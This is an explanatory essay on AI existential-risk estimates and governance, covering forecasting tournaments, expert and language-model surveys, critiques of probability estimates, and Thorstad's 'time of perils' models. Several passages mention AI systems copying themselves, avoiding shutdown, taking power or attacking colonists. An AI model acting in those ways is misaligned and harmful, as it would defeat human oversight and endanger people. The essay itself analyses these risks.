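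A fixed limit would become less effective over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years the same limit would allow a model that would have needed about 81 times as much computing power at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. MIRI's draft restricts such research, but inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a large data centre.

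There are ways to slow AI down without stopping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage, or that countries could agree to require safety tests before release. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found more of the available software improvements now, AI would have fewer left to discover all at once, and the fastest period might be less extreme. This would seem reckless to anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that researchers are far from knowing how to build a safe superintelligence.

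The first diplomatic steps are much more modest than a halt. In a July 2026 speech on governing AI, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #177 Part 2*, Xi Jinping supported openness and opposed losing control of the technology. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Such a channel could help keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it would not limit what either country builds.

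People who expect AI to spread slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, do not see the lack of a treaty as a serious failing, because they prefer to strengthen defences as problems appear. People who expect an intelligence explosion worry mainly that a treaty would come too late. Countries often take years to negotiate a treaty, and inspectors could not enforce it until they knew where the advanced chips were. Governments could start registering large stocks of chips now without committing themselves to a halt. If they wait until they are convinced that a halt is necessary, they may not have time to build the means of verifying it.

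## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found, and how far to trust them

Whether governments should prepare now for a halt to AI development depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Since 2022, researchers have asked forecasters, AI specialists and AI models to estimate that probability. The groups' median estimates range from about one in a thousand to one in five. People rarely changed their minds after hearing the other side's case.

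### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in hazards such as nuclear war, disease and AI. Participants estimated how likely it was that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and how likely it was that humanity would die out by then. They could earn money by persuading one another.

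The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the medians for all causes combined, and a comment under it gives the medians for nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the medians for AI. In the last two rows, the experts are specialists in the row's hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
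|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they differed almost as much on nuclear war. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for the others. A general sense of how easily the world could end seems to affect the estimates at least as much as knowledge of a particular danger.

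The groups also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord rates engineered pandemics more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

Few people changed their minds, but the format may be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled hasty notes from anonymous teammates. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

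The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism treats existential risk as a priority, and experts who already took such risks seriously may have been more willing to spend months discussing them.

When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A percentage scale may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. But even a tenfold effect would have reduced the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

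### A search for evidence that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people. Eleven were "concerned" specialists and eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

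Two groups, one concerned about AI and one sceptical, estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The organizers had picked people who strongly disagreed, so the two medians represent opposite ends of the debate and are weak evidence of what typical experts or superforecasters believe.

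The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. A concerned participant might start at 25%, give some reassuring event a 20% chance, and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two possibilities have to average out to the starting estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

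The two sides were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, though it was far from lethal.

The groups largely agreed about the longer term. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable on average, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics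 assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing everyone would be hard even for advanced AI.

The definition of catastrophe also kept the sceptics' figure low. It covered only extinction and collapses that held the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A commenter named Ryan objected that AI could take power while the economy grew and many people lived on, and guessed that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI would meet the definition. The institute replied that it had struggled to define outcomes such as a permanent dystopia precisely enough for a forecast, and hoped to find a better definition of an AI takeover for future projects. It had separately asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.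 But that question also excluded a bloodless takeover, so we can infer little from the sceptics' 0.12% about how likely they thought lock-in was.

### AI researchers, a panel and the machines

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was much larger, with answers from 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which set no deadline, asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

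One can therefore accurately report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, but neither figure describes a consensus. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that the survey itself found signs that its respondents were not accurate forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question in its mid-2026 survey of AI experts, which also covered the decline of democracies. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, as defined in the 2022 tournament. They gave separate estimates for rapid progress, in which AI at least matches the best humans by 2030, and for slow progress, in which it is still only a capable assistant.

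| AI catastrophe by | Median, slow progress | Median, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, and they are for global rather than existential catastrophe. A reader who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything between them, would put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make it harder to describe AI as only an assistant, but the rapid scenario also requires AI to master physical work.

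The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The superforecasters in the survey also thought AI would probably cause serious harm by 2050. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by then was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about whether people will respond to early harm in time.

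In November 2026 Kauk put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Most models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. Estimates rose with price, from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable.

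The agreement among models is poor evidence about the risk. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models had probably learned from many of the same texts. Counting the models as 241 more experts would mostly count human opinions again. The result matters more for public debate, because people who ask a chatbot may believe there is a consensus that human experts don't share.

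### Personal estimates from September 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from existing models low. He was concerned about superintelligence, for which he said Anthropic had no alignment plan yet.

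Several outlets shortened Hubinger's deadline. The Irish Times and Shendruk both gave it as 2030, and a summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed "the next decade" to "this decade". At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year. Even with the correct deadline, his estimate is very high. He gives extinction within ten years more than twice the chance that the median panel expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives a less severe AI catastrophe by 2050.

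Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. He spoke soon after Hubinger and used the same number and period, so he was probably endorsing Hubinger's figure rather than giving his own.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at about 50%. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report, he had thought for years that the risk lay between 10% and 90%, felt unable to be more precise, and eventually took the midpoint. He said the danger came mainly from what people do over the next few years to a decade, a timeframe for the decisions rather than the deaths.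 Irving (2026) repeated the figure in October in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

Shendruk lists several other public figures' estimates, including 10–25% for Dario Amodei and more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Her table gives no time frames, so the numbers can't be compared with Hubinger's or with one another.

### What the first results can tell us

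The tournament asked 172 questions, many of them about the near future so that researchers could check the participants' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions whose answers are now known.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

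Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

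The researchers found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. The superforecasters had therefore not earned more trust than the experts in this tournament, which weakens a common argument for preferring their low figures.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Only 38 questions have been settled, and most people did no better on them than a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions test whether people can avoid predicting too much change, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a break with the past that forecasters couldn't predict by extending a trend.

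We also can't infer from the mistakes about AI that the sceptics' risk estimates are far too low. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and still put the existential risk at about one in a thousand. Faster progress gives them some reason to raise that estimate. The panel's estimates for 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If superforecasters multiplied their 0.38% estimate for extinction by five, it would become 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

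Another finding seems to favour the sceptics. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Researchers are testing whether this ability is an early sign of accuracy, because the forecasts themselves can't be checked until 2100. But someone could predict a group's opinions well even if the whole group was wrong.

### Why some people reject the numbers

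Shendruk calls these estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, sees how widely they vary as a sign that forecasters have no idea. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the most careful version of this argument in 2024. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and think the forecasts may help companies, but say governments should not base policy on them.

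Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

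Forecasters could use a tested theory in place of past cases, but nobody has one. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Even if these estimates are right, they would help predict when such AI will arrive, not whether people could control it.

That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below a floor *ε* of 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the floor affects only one forecast in a hundred and does little harm there. Under a common scoring rule, the average loss is roughly *ε*², or one part in 10,000. Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the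 number of forecasts, so detecting the difference takes about

1/*ε*⁴ = 100 million forecasts

The calculation assumes a mixture of likely and unlikely events. A test made up only of rare events would expose the fault much sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. By that person's figures, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens, but almost certainly none will. The harder problem is finding 300 rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to be relevant.

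Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that self-selection, apart from the optimizer's curse, makes the estimates too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament's figures on effective altruism support this suspicion about the experts.

They also argue, less convincingly, that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of a range, because scoring rules heavily penalize giving almost no chance to something that then happens. But someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally good estimates should act on the average, about 0.5%, whether or not the forecast is scored.

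Their argument is partly about democracy. A government that restricts what people may build or publish owes them a justification, and a guess that nobody can explain is not enough. They therefore want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, and add that these restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

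### Deciding without a reliable estimate

Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of forecasters in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that probabilities let people check who has been right about AI's progress and can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. This answers the objection about track records only for events that people can observe, such as advances in AI's abilities.

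People who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015% for a techno-optimist. Without Khan's number, it would have been hard to see how differently they were using the word.

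A single probability can still hide how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Only one side is certain to have a star, so the evidence for a star has a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

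Two people could both put the risk from AI at 25% and mean very different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%, while the other might know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Irving's position resembles a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 90%, but a policymaker who heard only "50%" would not know that.

Lohn's method has its own difficulties. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, it is about 4%. Lohn still advises policymakers to ask for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

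They should also ask what the forecaster assumes people will do. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. A reader commenting on an essay by Hanania suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If a government decided not to regulate because of such a forecast, it would remove one of the conditions that made the forecast low.

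How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that weighing costs against benefits requires a fairly accurate probability, while choosing which danger to tackle first may only require knowing which is more likely. People who need to cooperate may only need to agree on an upper or lower limit. Rowe and Beard also warn that a wrong or overconfident number can do more harm than having no number.

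Sometimes a person can act without knowing the total risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he didn't know how worried to be. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure is the same whether the risk falls from 20% to 19.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, but a risk that starts below 0.1% can't fall by that much. The argument also assumes that the institute's work would lower the risk by 0.1 points.

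An invented example shows when the disagreement between the concerned and the sceptics would matter. Suppose that a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that a government would accept its cost to save 100,000 lives on average. With eight billion people alive, the rule is worthwhile if the risk is above

100,000 / (8 billion × 0.1) = 0.0125%

The concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are both well above that, so both groups should support the rule. One sceptic in the 2023 project similarly said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

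Now suppose that a worldwide halt would cut the risk in half, but would delay medical advances that would have saved 100 million lives. It is worthwhile only if the risk is above

100 million / (8 billion × 0.5) = 2.5%

At 20% the halt is easily justified, and at 0.12% it would cost about twenty times as many lives as it saved.

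## Whether the danger will pass

Parfit and Bostrom were most concerned about the loss of everyone who might live later, which a count of people alive today leaves out. Bostrom calculated that a billion people living on Earth for another billion years would make 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this treats humanity as safe for the whole billion years once it avoids one catastrophe. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times as high.

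People who think the danger is high need a reason to expect it to fall. If it stays high, a catastrophe they prevent this century will probably happen in one of the next few.

### If the risk stays the same

*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

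*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If every century carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, the expected value of the future is only four times that of one century of human life, compared with 999 times if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future that follows, which add up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

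*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of halving the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly.

If people measure a reduction in risk in percentage points, pessimism makes prevention less valuable. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only half a year if it starts at 20%.

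Thorstad considers several assumptions that might make reducing risk more valuable on the pessimist's view. One is that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one, but such growth helps the optimist far more. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. Lowering the risk in every future century doesn't help the pessimist much either. At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century.

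The correction can change what a donor should fund. On one of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's models, a $250 billion programme against biological threats would cost $18–50 per year of life saved if it lowered the biological risk by 1% in every century for a million years. Thorstad recalculated this for a programme that helps only in the present century. The cost rose to $35,000–100,000 with a total risk of 20% a century, and to $1,800–5,000 with a total risk of 1%. His benchmark for the best health charities is about $100.

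These models assess the value of prevention for a given level of risk, so they don't show that the risk is low. They also don't undermine Shulman and Thornley's argument for spending more on prevention, because it counts only the benefits to people already alive. Thorstad disputes the further claim that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than anything else people could do.

### If the danger is temporary

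The time of perils hypothesis changes the result. Suppose that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a low level for good. Write *V* for the value of that safe future. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *f* × *V*

The first part is always less than *fv*, so the second determines whether the total is much larger than *fv*. The second part is the added chance of surviving this century, *fr*, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of reaching safety.

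Take a risk of 20% for two centuries, a later risk of 0.1%, and a 10% cut in this century's risk. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the second part is

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999*v* ≈ 16*v*

In the simple model, the same cut was worth a tenth of a century. The gain depends heavily on how soon the danger ends and how far it falls:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
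|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and the other for a year, and both can expect long lives if they survive. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second has practically no chance of surviving the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

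A higher estimate of the risk can strengthen the case for prevention if the dangerous period is short. For a proportional cut, the second part of the formula is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. If there are two dangerous centuries, raising the estimate makes prevention more valuable until the estimate reaches 50% a century, but if there are twenty, the value starts to fall once the estimate passes 5%.

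So the pessimist's argument works only if the danger ends soon and leaves very little risk behind. But most pessimists blame today's risk on new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. On its own, that suggests the risk will rise, unless people's restraint catches up with their power.

### Growing wiser

Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord hopes that humanity will mature. He treats it as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stayed much as they are.

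Thorstad objects that neither of them explains how this would happen or why it would lower the risk so far. He uses unity as a test case. If a country with 5% of the world's people acted for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so preventing extinction should matter at most twenty times as much to it. But the risk would have to become 200 times smaller to fall from 20% to 0.1%. Patience has a similar limit. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

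The comparison with unity is loose, because caring twenty times as much about a risk doesn't make it twenty times smaller. A united world might ban a dangerous technology that rival states would never agree to give up, and remove almost all of the danger at once. It might also spend twenty times as much and achieve little. Thorstad is right, though, that people who appeal to wisdom express a hope without describing how it would come true. The talks on sharing pathogens are still unfinished years after Covid-19, which doesn't suggest that living through a disaster quickly makes governments wise.

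### Growing richer

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more precise mechanism in 2020, suggesting that existential risk might rise and then fall as people grow richer. Economists have suggested that pollution follows such a path, called an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrializes and falling once people are rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment. As people grow richer, an extra purchase adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose if civilization ends, so they become willing to give up more for safety.

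Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has three objections. Aschenbrenner's first model made consumption the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Safety research can also create dangers. Ord, for example, opposes developing ways to deflect asteroids, because people could use them to steer one towards the Earth. And the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but countries have strong reasons to spend too little.

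A later version answers the first objection. In the model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, present, technology raises the risk directly. Let *A* be the level of technology, which also limits how much people can consume, and let *x* be the share of that limit they actually consume. They sacrifice the rest for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying to detect new diseases. In the authors' simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to

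*A* × *x*²

If people go on consuming all they can, the risk doubles whenever technology, *A*, doubles. But consumption, *C*, is *A* × *x*, so the risk is also proportional to *C*²/*A*. A society that kept its consumption constant while its technology doubled would therefore halve its risk. The model's society falls between these two cases, because its consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than its technology.

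In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's welfare than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their value for how quickly these gains shrink from the middle of economists' estimates, and it meets the condition. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk reaches about 0.1% a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. The planner in the model discounts the future by 2% a year, so this result doesn't depend on anyone caring much about distant generations.

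In the long run the yearly risk falls by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. At that pace it would take more than a thousand years after the peak to reach 0.1% a century. That is much longer than the two dangerous centuries in the worked example, but humanity still has a good chance of avoiding catastrophe because the risk never reaches 20% a century and keeps falling. A long dangerous period therefore doesn't necessarily make prevention pointless.

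Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak isn't a forecast. They also leave Thorstad's other two objections unanswered. They assume that sacrifices for safety always reduce the risk, and that policy is the best available given how much the planner cares about the future, though they concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusions. Aschenbrenner had warned in 2020 that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth raised the risk strongly and safety research soon ran into diminishing returns.

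AI could arrive before rising wealth has had time to reduce the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if advanced AI's values are locked in before people realize that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the measures that Aschenbrenner's model predicts. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, which is before the risk peaks in the simulation.

The models also bear on whether to slow technology down. If the danger comes from having certain technologies, people may be safer passing quickly through the most dangerous stage. In the simulation, a sudden leap of ten years raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero. But if the danger comes from inventing technologies, faster progress can raise or lower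 the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose rules for particular technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation.

### Spreading beyond Earth

Sagan thought that every surviving civilization must eventually travel into space, because a single disaster can destroy a species that lives on one planet. Thorstad accepts that settlements elsewhere would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from such natural hazards at only about one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad thinks an AI system able to control the whole Earth could probably also overcome a few Martian colonists, and that terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth could probably get their virus to Mars. Settlements around other stars would be safer, but they are probably many millennia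 away.

In reply, Rendall (2024) argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlers would cut themselves off on purpose. They might leave for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and refuse all contact with other worlds. A dangerous message can't harm people who don't receive it, and an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down a distant, isolated group. Humanity would still have a long future even if only a few settlements survived.

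In a comment, titotal answered that a hostile AI system could send a probe, so it would not need anyone to receive a message. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would be far more fragile than a city on Earth. If an AI system had a reason to kill isolated islanders, such as wanting every resource, it would have the same reason to attack the colony. Another commenter noted that settlers would need advanced technology to stay alive and might depend on supplies from Earth for a long time.

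Even a colony that needs Earth could be useful if it outlasted a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then sent people home. But neither extra colonies nor scattered communities on Earth help much against a danger that would reach all of them. Ord thinks unaligned AI is almost completely this kind of danger.

Space settlement might also create new dangers. According to The Space Review, Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts it in the same category as nuclear war and advises people not to attempt it for at least several centuries. Chris's *Security Among The Stars* argues that settlement could make humanity considerably safer at a manageable cost if people do it properly. Neither view gives a pessimist much reason to expect a sharp fall in risk within a century or two.

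### If AI ends the danger

Many people who worry about AI also expect it to end the time of perils. They think a well-aligned superintelligence would block hostile AI, defend against engineered diseases and prevent wars. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote but sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, because the idea is probably pessimists' main reason for expecting safety soon.

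*Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall's broader reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear war could break out in any year that nuclear weapons exist. Superintelligence may be more like a transition that humanity goes through once, after which much of the danger is over. It may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it would pose no risk in any century.

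In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of each step to a more capable system from the danger of each month spent running the existing one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project with a 75% chance that people lose control for good during an 18-month rush to superhuman AI. In one alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original path up to a year late. By then it has more chips, so it can keep much of its computing power on safety, and the risk falls to 8%.

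This result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy in his scenario can keep the monthly risk under its ceiling and finish within a year of the original date. The danger of running a system would also continue after the rush was over. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1% a month for each company. Humanity might accept that much risk for a short transition, but if it continued, it would come to about 11% a year and make catastrophe almost certain within a century.

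Surviving the arrival of AI would not be enough to make humanity safe. The other hazards in Ord's table add up to a risk of about 9% a century. If that risk never changed, the future would be worth only about ten centuries in Thorstad's simple model. AI would also have to reduce these risks and keep them low. An AI system or government powerful enough to do that might be impossible to remove, so relying on one could end in lock-in.

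In *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) breaks the argument for this hope into 18 premises, including that AI is dangerous now, that aligned AI could solve the other risks, that the future would be good and that morality gives great weight to its size. He thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, perhaps below 1%. But multiplying 18 uncertain claims can mislead in the same way as multiplying Carlsmith's six steps. If each premise is 90% likely given the others, the whole argument is 15% likely, and it drops below 1% only when the average is under about 77%. Bernard also says the argument may not need every premise.

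Supporters of prevention reply that even a small chance that the danger will pass is enough to justify their work. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, would survive long enough to reach it. These odds make prevention a hundred times less valuable than if safety were certain, but its value is still astronomical. One reader commented that this argument makes prevention much less attractive to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, since the case now depends on a powerful technology removing every other risk.

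Under Thorstad's own formula, even a small credence that the danger will pass can greatly raise the value of reducing risk now. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century, which would require protection even from supervolcanoes. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives that future a 5% chance should value the cut at about 800 centuries, while someone who gives it a one in a million chance should value it at hardly more than the simple model does. Rendall suggests a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and when a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he called it a subjective judgement. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass soon, but they don't justify odds as long as one in a million.
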